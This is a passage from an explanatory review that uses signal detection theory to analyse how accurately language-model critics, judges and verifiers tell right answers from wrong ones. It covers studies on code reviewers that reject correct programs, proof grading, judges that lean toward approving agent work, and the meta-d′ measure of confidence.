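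False alarms also fell somewhat as generators improved, so the critics passed a larger share of both right and wrong answers from strong generators. Part of the fall in the hit rate may therefore be a shift in the criterion. For illustration, suppose Qwen2.5-72B's false-alarm rate was 10% on the weaker model's answers. If it stayed at 10% on the stronger model's answers, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.75 to 0.33. If it dropped to 3%, d′ fell only to about 0.93.

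A hit rate of 17% is also too low for a critic that solves each problem independently, unless it can solve at most 17% of them, because H in the formula above is never less than p. Qwen2.5-72B solved around 40% of one fairly hard group of mathematics problems. It seems more likely that a coherent wrong solution misled the critic, and that it failed to use some of what it could have worked out alone.

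### Medium and hard problems

Averaged over all problems, critics with more generation skill were more accurate, and the relationship was nearly linear. Zhou and colleagues found that this relationship varied with the difficulty of the problems. On medium problems, which the models solved in 40–50% of attempts, the correlation between generation skill and accuracy was above 0.9. On hard problems, which they solved in 10–30% of attempts, accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 0.65, and in the other two subjects it hardly changed with generation skill.

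The researchers suggest that critics need a certain level of skill at generating answers before they can judge hard problems reliably, and that none of these models reached it. Their mathematics examples allow a rough check. The last column shows what a critic would score if it solved each problem independently, compared its answer with the generator's, and never made the same mistake as the generator.

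| Share of attempts that solved the problem | Critic | Generation skill | Balanced accuracy | Solving and comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | about 0.4 | about 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | about 0.6 | about 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | about 0.8 | about 0.75 | 0.9 |

On the harder problems, Qwen3-32B solved many more than Qwen2.5-72B but judged answers no better. On the medium problems, it would have scored 0.8 by solving each one and comparing answers, even if all its mistakes had matched the generator's, but it scored lower. These figures don't refute the view, which treats a critic's ability to solve problems only as an upper limit on how well it can judge. But they suggest that something other than generation skill limited Qwen3-32B's judging.

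Critics also differed on the easiest problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of them, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. Knowing the right answer evidently did not guarantee that a critic would notice a subtle error in another answer.

On hard verbal reasoning problems, some critics had a balanced accuracy below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A critic that solves the problem itself and compares answers can score this low when there are few options. If a question has three options and the critic always picks a wrong one, it flags every correct answer. It also passes half the wrong answers, because a generator that is wrong picks the same one of the two wrong options half the time. The critic's balanced accuracy is then 0.25.

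The main trends held for the larger Qwen3-235B and under two other prompts, including one that told the critic to solve the problem before judging. With extended reasoning on, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B still raised more false alarms on harder problems and still found stronger generators' errors harder to catch. They also caught fewer errors on harder problems, which the other critics had not consistently done.

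The practical benefit of a critic also depends on the generator. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to discard answers it judged wrong. This cut the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, because the smaller model's errors were easier to catch. The strongest generators gained little from the same filter.

### Judges on questions they answered wrongly

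Models that solve more problems also tend to be better at most other tasks, so a correlation between solving and judging across models is weak evidence that one limits the other. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) instead compared how well each judge graded answers to questions it had answered correctly and to questions it had missed. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, and the team added 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Human experts then graded 1,200 answers from six models released in 2024, five of which also served as judges.

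The table shows agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges graded one answer at a time, either with no help or with a correct answer written by an expert.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, expert reference |
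|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Kappa depends on the base rate, which complicates the comparison. A critic with H = 0.8 and F = 0.2 has a kappa of 0.60 when half the answers are wrong but only 0.35 when 90% are, and questions that one model misses are probably hard for the others as well. A second test kept the base rate constant by having the judges choose between two answers, exactly one of which was correct. GPT-4o's kappa still fell from 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly to 0.30 on those it had missed, and Phi-4's fell from 0.67 to −0.08.

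These results are the best support for the view among the studies of 2024 models, though they don't show a strict limit. GPT-4o's 0.30 has a margin of error of 0.09, so the model could tell some right answers from wrong ones on questions it had missed. It may also have been able to answer some of those questions on another attempt.

The results with reference answers are more informative than the correlation. Given an expert's answer, the judges agreed well with the experts even on questions the judges had themselves answered wrong. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied subtly wrong references, the judges marked more correct answers as wrong, as a critic would if it solved the problem itself, got it wrong, and compared answers. References taken at random from other questions did not have this effect.

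Tan and colleagues compared judging with solving on the same questions. *JudgeBench* has 350 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, one correct and one wrong, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge compares each pair twice, in opposite orders, and its two verdicts must not contradict each other. The overall scores for solving and judging were close. GPT-4o scored 54.6% at solving and 56.6% at judging, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%.

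That closeness is partly due to how the two tasks are scored. A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would score about 25%, while a solver that guessed on ten-option multiple-choice questions would score 10%. The averages also hide large differences between subjects. In mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 37.5% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. In coding, it solved 64.3% of the problems but judged only 26.2% of the pairs correctly, barely above chance. If a model's ability to solve problems determined how well it could judge answers, it's hard to see why its judging score would be higher than its solving score in mathematics but lower in coding.

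Newer models score far higher. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports JudgeBench scores as high as 93.5% for Kimi-K3 and 90.9% for Qwen 3.6-27B, although the pairs may not be exactly the same. The low scores from 2024 therefore don't show how well current critics judge.

### Grading proofs in 2026

Proofs are a demanding test because many have no final answer to check against a reference. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open-weight models on AI-written proofs of Olympiad problems that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' rate of missing flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, but their false-alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points. Their verdicts also changed more often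 when the team repeated a question.

The critic typically missed errors in one of two ways. Sometimes it repeated the proof's faulty step and declared it valid. Other times it filled a gap with its own argument and then passed the proof as if that argument had been there. The second kind of miss is hard to explain by a strict limit on what the critic could work out itself, because it supplied the missing mathematics and still didn't report the gap.

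Naik and colleagues then used Claude Code, a coding agent, to search for prompts that prevented these failures. With one prompt, the critic had to repair the proof and flag it if the repair was more than trivial. GPT-OSS-120B identified the specific error in all but a handful of 140 flawed proofs when its results from 12 prompts were combined. No single prompt did this, and some led the model to wrongly flag more than a third of correct proofs, so the combined result shows what the model can find but not how well it works as a critic.

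A more usable version combined 12 verdicts, five from a general prompt and seven from specialised ones, and accepted a proof only if at least eight were favourable. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the frontier models. Misses and false alarms both fell, which a change of threshold alone could not achieve, so the critic's sensitivity had improved even though the model was unchanged.

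This is strong evidence that generation skill did not limit the small models' first verdicts. It's weaker evidence that they can judge proofs of problems they could not solve, because the study did not compare each verdict with the same model's ability to solve that problem. Twelve attempts at a solution would presumably also have done better than one.

The same experiments show why balanced accuracy is an imperfect measure of what a critic knows. A stricter step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points, mainly by making it reject correct proofs. A change in threshold (c) can cause large losses of this kind even when sensitivity (d′) stays the same. A critic with a d′ of 2 has a balanced accuracy of 84% when c is 0 and 74% when c is 1 or −1. Some of the relationship Zhou and colleagues found between generation skill and accuracy could likewise come from better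 models having better-placed thresholds.

Small critics have done less well in other work. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports abandoning OPC-R1-8B, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS-120B as proof checkers for a benchmark because they were either too inaccurate or biased in favour of certain generators. Naik and colleagues tuned their prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, so its usefulness probably depends a great deal on the instructions.

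*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that accepting incorrect proofs was the most common error at every level of ability. DeepSeek-V3 accepted all 247 incorrect proofs, while GPT-5.2 accepted 12%.

Awarding partial credit is even harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7, and their agreement was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements most. None of the 20 models agreed with the expert grades that closely, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, so knowing a correct proof was not enough to match the experts.

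Ospanov and colleagues improved grading without changing the underlying model, as the combined prompts also did. They had the model write a case for each possible grade, then repeatedly score those cases for fairness, with more attempts going to the grades that looked promising. This improved agreement with the experts by 26.4% over an earlier grading method.

### Judging and solving come apart

Training can separate the skill of judging answers from the skill of solving problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training small models only to solve problems barely improved their judgments and sometimes made them worse. Training them to check their own solutions made them much better critics, including of another model's solutions. In JudgeBench, training Llama-3.1-8B as a judge raised its score from 40.9% to 53.4%, not far below the 56.9%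 scored by Llama 3.1 405B without such training.

A critic may also have evidence that it did not have to work out, such as the expert's answer in the tests by Krumdick and colleagues. For code, the evidence can be the result of running the program. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare records of AI agents working on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In the successful attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed attempt, it tested the new query only on a database it had made. Gemini 2.5 Flash could spot this difference by reading the records, without having to write the query.

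When the critic scored pairs of attempts, one successful and one failed, on a coarse scale, it gave the successful one the higher score 73.1% of the time. This rose to 77.5% when Kwok and colleagues used a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The finer scale added no information about the task, so the coarse scores had understated how well the critic could distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

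The view is worth testing only if "work out" means answering the question unaided. A defender could also count following a record or comparing an answer with a reference. But if the term covers whatever the critic can do with the answer and all the evidence in front of it, the view becomes trivially true and no longer ties judging to generation skill. Cases in which models judge facts they cannot produce, as Davidson and colleagues found with basketball scores, count against the unaided version as a general rule. That version still fairly describes what Zhou and colleagues saw in the models of 2024 and early 2025 on problems with no reference, no tests and a strong generator.

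Some bad verdicts have little to do with ability. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a university-level problem about spanning trees that asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement, even though one direction was false. Strong generators gave a counterexample, but AI judges took marks off because the task had asked for a proof. One judge did so despite writing that the student's "mathematical insight is superior to the flawed problem statement".

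## The view that many verdicts reflect a threshold, not knowledge

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports that GPT-4o rejected 36% of correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 88% of the same programs when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. The longer prompt contained no new information about the programs.

On the third view of what critics know, results like this are common. Critics know something, on this view, but differences in hit rate between critics, or between two prompts for one critic, come largely from the criterion, c, rather than from sensitivity, d′. If this is right, a critic's hit rate is poor evidence of how well it can tell wrong answers from right ones.

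### Code reviewers that reject correct programs

Jin and Chen gave five models a written requirement and a program, with no tests to run. The programs came from three sets of exercises with more than 700 tasks, and each task had a correct version and a buggy one. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, and another also asked for an explanation. The longest asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code.

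The table compares the shortest and longest prompts on MBPP, the largest of the three sets. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates. GPT-4o caught every bug with the longest prompt, so its values for that prompt depend on the usual correction for perfect scores.

| Model | Flags buggy code | Flags correct code | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% → 100% | 36% → 88% | 2.1 → 1.9 | −0.7 → −2.1 |
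| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% → 95% | 58% → 62% | 1.3 → 1.3 | −0.9 → −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% → 92% | 35% → 40% | 1.7 → 1.7 | −0.4 → −0.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 95% → 96% | 61% → 74% | 1.3 → 1.1 | −0.9 → −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% → 98% | 75% → 88% | 1.1 → 0.9 | −1.2 → −1.6 |

With the longer prompt, all five models became more likely to reject code, but none became noticeably better at telling buggy code from correct code. Judged only by bugs caught, the prompt would have looked like an improvement for every model.

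Longer prompts can also make a model less likely to call an answer wrong. On HumanEval, another of the sets, asking Mistral Small for an explanation lowered its false-alarm rate from 36% to 31% and raised its share of missed bugs from 7% to 15%.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. In 61 cases, GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, and in 93% of those it had rejected the code while the explanation read as approval. A tendency to reject code would explain these cases well, but they are few. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 451 programs on MBPP alone with the longest prompt, and most of its explanations supported its verdicts.

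Some of the rejections may have been justified, because a short requirement can be read in more than one way. But that ambiguity would raise the measured false-alarm rate for every prompt, so it can't easily explain a jump from 36% to 88% on the same programs.

To reduce false alarms, Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix on tests, and overruled the model's rejection if the original passed. This cut GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on MBPP from 89% to 40%, while the share of bugs it missed rose only from zero to 0.4%. The tests supplied information that GPT-4o had lacked, so the improvement is weak evidence of what the model knew.

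### An earlier audit in the context

Asking for a fix changes the task because the model has to write more. Mazaheri and Mazaheri kept the text of the task exactly the same and changed only what came before it. They used 929 correct and 929 incorrect solutions from ProcessBench, matched by problem source, and tested three open-weight models with five wordings of the request. Each model judged each solution eight times so that the researchers could detect small changes in how often it flagged a solution.

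Before some requests, they inserted an exchange in which the same model had audited and then repaired a different solution. For comparison, they inserted an exchange of the same length in which the model only restated a problem in its own words. These tests used 465 of the correct solutions.

Compared with the restatement, the audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Ministral-3-14B's rate fell by a further four to six points when the solution it had audited and repaired really was wrong, although one might expect finding an error to raise the rate. It was the only model that gave a clean test of this effect. Different parts of the exchange mattered for different models, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri do not settle on a mechanism.

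The next table shows results for the main wording, first with nothing before the request and then with the audit and repair. The d′ and c values are again calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% | 2.22 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% → 88.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
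| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% → 95.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

Ministral had the highest hit rate of the three models but the lowest sensitivity, so ranking them by errors caught would put Ministral first even though it was the worst at telling wrong answers from right ones.

The criterion, c, moved toward flagging less in all 15 combinations, and the shift remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons in 13. The change in d′ was not significant after correction in any combination, but the test for d′ was only half as sensitive. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate came from separate sets of solutions, so their sampling errors were independent. This means that z(H) − z(F), which is d′, has the same standard error as z(H) + z(F). Since c is half of that sum with the sign reversed, its standard error is half as large. A change in d′ must therefore be twice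 as big as a change in c to reach significance.

For Qwen3.6-27B, the estimated rise in d′ (about 0.09) was larger than the rise in c (about 0.06). The estimate of d′ rose in 13 of the 15 combinations. The five wordings reused the same solutions, so these 13 results are not independent, but a small gain in sensitivity is quite possible.

The evidence for a pure threshold shift is stronger with explicit reasoning switched on. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested this with the two Qwen models and one wording. In both models, d′ changed by less than 0.01, while c rose by 0.09 in one and 0.06 in the other. But the margins of error allow a change in d′ of nearly 0.1 in either direction.

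One of the researchers also checked 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand, to see whether the model had noticed real faults that the annotators had missed. Forty-one were wrong, eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one probably reflected a mistake in the answer key. In one case the model agreed that five trees bearing six lemons a year give 300 lemons in ten years, then flagged the step over its units. None of the 21 flags for arithmetic or algebra was defensible, and those two categories accounted for 97% of the drop in false alarms that followed the audit and repair. The added leniency therefore seems to have removed mostly baseless flags, though nobody repeated the check independently.

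The effect's direction is consistent partly because of how Mazaheri and Mazaheri chose the models. Before the main test, they measured whether each candidate's false-alarm rate responded to a reworded request, an appeal for leniency or an appeal for strictness. Two Gemma 4 models responded to none of these, so they were screened out. The audit and repair had no clear effect in the smaller model and raised false alarms by 1.6 points in the larger one, Gemma-4-31B. The finding therefore describes critics whose thresholds respond to framing, which evidently excludes some critics.

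### Critics that approve too much

Other critics lean heavily toward approval. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), models that could read both screenshots and text judged about 1,300 attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on websites and desktop computers. They passed so many failed attempts that the researchers named the pattern "agreement bias". The signal detection measure c was positive in all 14 configurations tested, ranging from about 0.15 for GPT-5 to about 1.1 for the small Gemini 2.5 Lite.

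A low hit rate in these tests did not always mean low sensitivity. GPT-4.1 mini caught only 40% of the failed attempts, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 caught 62%. But GPT-4.1 mini rejected just 4% of the successful attempts, against 20% for o1. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.1 for o1, with criteria of 1.0 and 0.3. If the formulas' assumption of equal spreads holds, GPT-4.1 mini was better at telling failure from success, even though it missed more failures.

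Taking a majority vote over several verdicts barely helped. On the web tasks, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's hit rate from 47% to 48%. Voting reduces random variation, but a critic that passes a failed attempt more often than not will usually pass it by majority. This bias also persisted across 28 scoring templates.

Similar results come from other fields. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong. At that ratio, a critic that wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers would pass about 75% of wrong ones.

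*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such critics, concludes that they generally lean toward accepting answers. One exception it gives is the mathematics model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. Code reviewers and judges of agents also lean in opposite directions, so language models don't all share one tendency.

Andrade and colleagues found that agreement bias was worse when the judge was weak or the agent strong. Even if the bias is only a habit, it can appear to grow with a stronger agent, because c measures the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two distributions of evidence. If a stronger agent's attempts show fewer signs of trouble, whether they fail or succeed, both distributions move down, and a critic that keeps its threshold in the same place will have a higher c. Nobody can tell from the two rates alone whether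 the critic became more lenient or the work came to look better.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* avoids this problem by placing thresholds on a fixed scale, although it studies when a model should act, not whether an answer is wrong. The model decides whether to use a tool in some physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. A rule calculates how much the tool would help, from −3 to 3, and the correct answer changes from no to yes just above zero. Two releases of Mistral Small had thresholds of about 2.2 and −1.1, a difference that model size can't explain because both have the same number of parameters. The first tended to say yes only when the tool would help a lot, while the second would say yes even to a tool that did some harm.

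The same experiments distinguished a bias against using the tool from a bias toward the word "no". The researchers reversed the question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant the tool should be used. In four of the 16 models, a bias toward "no" explained nearly all the apparent bias against using the tool. The other 12 were still biased against using it after the researchers accounted for the bias toward "no". A critic's bias toward "incorrect" could likewise be partly a bias toward the word itself.

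### Warnings about misinformation

A warning is an obvious way to make a critic more careful. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of warning on three models that rated the credibility of 250 genuine items and 250 AI-written ones. They measured how far the warnings shifted the criterion. They also measured AUC, which here is the chance that a genuine item received a higher rating than an AI-written one.

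Most of the added messages changed the criterion more than the AUC. With Llama 3.1 8B, an unrelated message moved the criterion toward distrust by 0.28 and left the AUC at 0.67. With GPT-OSS-20B, a bare warning that misleading claims might appear moved the criterion toward distrust by 0.35, but an unrelated message moved it by 0.37, so the shift in that model did not depend on the content of the warning.

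Some prompts also improved the AUC. The bare warning raised it from 0.755 to 0.816 for Gemma 2 27B and from 0.672 to 0.713 for Llama. For GPT-OSS-20B, a general instruction to be sceptical raised it from 0.726 to 0.821 and produced the largest threshold shift, 1.36.

However, these AUC figures measure how well a model separates AI-written items from genuine ones, not how well it detects falsehoods. Two annotators examined 150 of the AI-written items and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none verifiably false. A model that trusted the AI-written items as much as the genuine ones would have been right about most of them, but its AUC would have been only 0.5.

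Kanaan and colleagues ran a second test with 196 notices that they knew to be false, each paired with a legitimate one. The warnings raised the AUC of the credibility ratings in all five models tested, by 0.02 to 0.20, but their effect on the models' actions was less selective. After the bare warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out 7% of the harmful requests instead of 29%, but also only 48% of the legitimate ones instead of 89%. If failing to act counts as a flag, its d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4 while c fell from 0.3 to −0.8, which means the warning mostly made the model more cautious about acting on either kind of request.

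### What remains after moving the threshold

A critic with a strong bias may still distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well, because its threshold can be moved. In the ProcessBench tests, Ministral's balanced accuracy was 64%, against 86% for Qwen3.6-27B. With neutral thresholds and the same d′ values, the two would score about 75% and 87%. On this estimate, the threshold accounts for about half of the 22-point gap and sensitivity for the rest. The estimate for Ministral is rough because its threshold was so far from neutral that the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions.

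Moving a threshold is harder in practice than in the formulas. Mazaheri and Mazaheri told the models that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that critics get more blame for false alarms than for misses. This cut false alarms by 14 points for Ministral and four for Qwen3.6-27B, but had no clear effect on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, even though the earlier audit and repair had shifted that model. Cacioli found that raising the sampling temperature changed sensitivity as well as the criterion.

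A more direct method is to alter a critic's internal activations. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, collected flawed solutions that a critic sometimes passed and sometimes caught. For each outcome, they averaged the critic's activations just before it discussed the faulty step, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to Qwen3-8B's activations while it judged new solutions cut its missed errors by up to a third. A matching adjustment toward leniency cut its false alarms by up to 57%. Each adjustment made the other kind of mistake more common, as expected from a threshold shift.

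The researchers take this as a sign that the critic leans toward a verdict on a step before it writes its check. That fits the threshold view, but the critic has already read the whole solution by then, so the activations could also contain evidence about the error.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues then made the adjustment selective. They trained a small classifier to estimate from the critic's activations whether a solution was correct, and used that estimate to push the critic toward strictness or leniency. With Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school problems, the critic found the right faulty step in 27% of flawed solutions, up from 22%, and passed 83% of correct solutions, up from 77%. Moving one threshold for all solutions could not improve both rates, so the critic's activations therefore contained information that its verdicts did not reflect. But this classifier, like the one Gekhman and colleagues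 used for factual questions, was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so the critic might not be able to use that information on its own.

Andrade and colleagues got a similar improvement without labels or extra training. They asked the judge to describe what a successful attempt would look like before it saw the agent's work, and then to judge the work against that description. GPT-5's hit rate rose from 78% to 87%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 14% to 15%. Across the 14 configurations, c fell by about 0.3 on average and d′ rose by about 0.2, and d′ rose in all but one configuration. The judges became stricter, but they also got better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, because they used knowledge of the task that they had neglected in their first verdicts.

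Some apparent bias also has a reasonable cause. In the restaurant audits by Chen and colleagues, when the customer reviews did not name the restaurant, about 60% of the reasons models gave for false alarms were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Once the reviews were labelled, the models stopped giving that reason and false alarms became much rarer. With the most elaborate account of checking steps, qwen3-next-80b's false-alarm rate fell from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, the three open-weight models rejected more correct recommendations as the account grew more detailed, but the two Claude models did not.

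## Scoring confidence against an ideal observer

People use a critic's confidence to choose which of its verdicts to recheck. Researchers often score that confidence with the type 2 AUC, the chance that a right verdict received more confidence than a wrong one. In *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) objected that existing scores also depend on the judge's skill at the task and its bias toward one response. They proposed meta-d′, which compares the judge's confidence ratings with those of an ideal observer. Meta-d′ and the M-ratio derived from it have since become standard in psychology, though psychologists still dispute how well they solve the problem.

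### Why type 2 AUC rises with d′

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) starts from the extreme case of a judge that guesses between two options. Its right answers are correct only by chance, so self-monitoring could not identify them, and its type 2 AUC is 0.5.

If a critic has some sensitivity, the distance between the evidence and its threshold is a clue to whether its verdict is right. Wrong verdicts mostly come from evidence that falls just on the wrong side of the threshold. When d′ is low, many right verdicts also come from evidence near the threshold, so distance does little to separate them from wrong ones. When d′ is high, most right verdicts come from evidence far from the threshold, so they are easier to distinguish.

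An ideal observer bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its verdict. If it has no bias and reports confidence on a fine scale, its type 2 AUC under the signal detection model is 0.66 when d′ is 1, 0.80 when d′ is 2 and 0.90 when d′ is 3. Its self-monitoring is perfect in all three cases. A type 2 AUC of 0.66 is therefore the best an unbiased critic with a d′ of 1 can do, but a poor result for one with a d′ of 3.

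Applying the d′ formula to the confidence ratings themselves, with a confident right verdict as the hit and a confident wrong verdict as the false alarm, does not fix this, because the result depends heavily on the observer's thresholds. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) showed this in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* by moving the thresholds of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1. With fairly ordinary settings, this "type 2 d′" could be 0.40 or 0.95, and with extreme settings it could fall below zero or exceed the observer's actual d′. The formula assumes two bell curves, but the verdict threshold cuts each distribution in two, so the evidence behind right and wrong verdicts does not form bell curves.

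### Deriving meta-d′

Maniscalco and Lau added confidence thresholds to the original model, which has distributions centred at −d′/2 and +d′/2 and a threshold at c. In this model, the critic reports high confidence in a flag when the evidence exceeds k₂, a threshold above c, and high confidence in a pass when it is below k₁, a threshold below c.

The model then determines how often each kind of verdict gets high confidence. This rate is the probability of a confident verdict of that kind divided by the probability of any verdict of that kind.

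| Verdict | Share with high confidence |
|---|---|
| Flags a wrong answer (right) | Φ(d′/2 − k₂) / Φ(d′/2 − c) |
| Flags a correct answer (mistaken) | Φ(−d′/2 − k₂) / Φ(−d′/2 − c) |
| Passes a correct answer (right) | Φ(d′/2 + k₁) / Φ(d′/2 + c) |
| Passes a wrong answer (mistaken) | Φ(−d′/2 + k₁) / Φ(−d′/2 + c) |

Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give an example with d′ = 2, no bias (c = 0) and confidence thresholds one unit either side, at −1 and +1. The observer is right Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. Because the arrangement is symmetrical, flags and passes have the same rates:

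right verdicts: Φ(0) / Φ(1) = 0.500 / 0.841 ≈ 59%

wrong verdicts: Φ(−2) / Φ(−1) = 0.023 / 0.159 ≈ 14%

Suppose a real critic, like the ideal observer, is unbiased, has a d′ of 2 and gives high confidence to 59% of its right verdicts, but gives it to 30% of its wrong ones. The ideal observer could not match this with any choice of confidence thresholds. If its threshold for high confidence were low enough to include 30% of its wrong verdicts, it would also include 75% of its right ones.

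An ideal observer with a smaller d′ could produce the critic's ratings, however. Solving the two equations for the observed rates gives a d′ of about 1.24, with confidence thresholds about 0.78 either side of zero. This is the critic's meta-d′. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives

M-ratio = 1.24 / 2 ≈ 0.6

The critic is right 84% of the time, but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer who is right 73% of the time.

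### Fitting a biased critic

When the critic is biased, the fit requires a rule for placing the ideal observer's threshold. Maniscalco and Lau hold the relative criterion, c′ = c/d′, at the value found in the critic's verdicts. In their example, d′ = 3 and c = 1, so the upper distribution is centred at 1.5 and the threshold is two-thirds of the way from the midpoint to that centre. For a trial meta-d′ of 1, the centre moves to 0.5. Keeping c at 1 would put the threshold twice as far from the midpoint as the centre, making the observer far more biased. Keeping c′ at 1/3 moves the threshold to 0.33, which is still two-thirds of the way to the centre.

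With c′ fixed, the unknowns are meta-d′ and the confidence thresholds. A scale with more than two levels has more thresholds and usually no exact solution. In that case, the fitting program uses maximum likelihood, searching for the values that make the observed rating counts most probable.

The fit also treats flags and passes separately, which matters for critics because of the base rate. Critic A, from the earlier example of two critics with equal sensitivity, flags 90% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones. If it is an ideal observer with confidence thresholds one unit on either side of its main threshold, it will report high confidence in 68% of its correct flags, 26% of its mistaken flags, 38% of its correct passes and 11% of its mistaken passes.

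If half the answers under review are wrong, critic A gives high confidence to 56% of its right verdicts and 23% of its wrong ones, for a type 2 AUC of 0.66. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, those figures become 40% and 26%, and the type 2 AUC drops to 0.57. The critic hasn't changed, but more of its right verdicts are now passes, and it is less often confident in those. The four separate rates stay the same, and so does meta-d′, which equals the critic's d′ of 1.53 in both tests.

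Separate fitting also avoids penalising a critic for having different standards of confidence for flags and passes. In another example from Maniscalco and Lau, the observer with a d′ of 2 requires more evidence for high confidence in one response than in the other. The overall share of its right verdicts given with high confidence falls from 59% to 54%, while the share for wrong verdicts stays at 14%. Meta-d′ treats this as an effect of where the thresholds are. Maniscalco and Lau acknowledge that one could instead call it a loss of self-knowledge, since the observer has failed to put its confidence in the two responses on a common scale. That failure matters to someone choosing which of a critic's verdicts to recheck, but meta-d′ does not measure it.

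### What a low M-ratio can mean

Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million judgments by an observer with a d′ of 2. Before the observer rated its confidence, its evidence picked up extra noise with the same spread as the original evidence. The fitted meta-d′ was 1.07, which reflected the loss of information, but the fit could not have shown that noise was the cause. Confidence thresholds that shift from one judgment to the next would also lower meta-d′, as Fleming and Lau point out.

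Meta-d′ can also exceed d′. Barrett and colleagues modelled an observer that keeps gathering evidence after it has answered, so its confidence draws on more evidence than its answer did. For this observer, meta-d′ was higher than d′ in almost all the cases they tried. It was lower in almost all cases where the evidence instead faded before the confidence rating. A critic that gives its verdict first and then reasons about how confident to be could have an M-ratio above 1 for the same reason.

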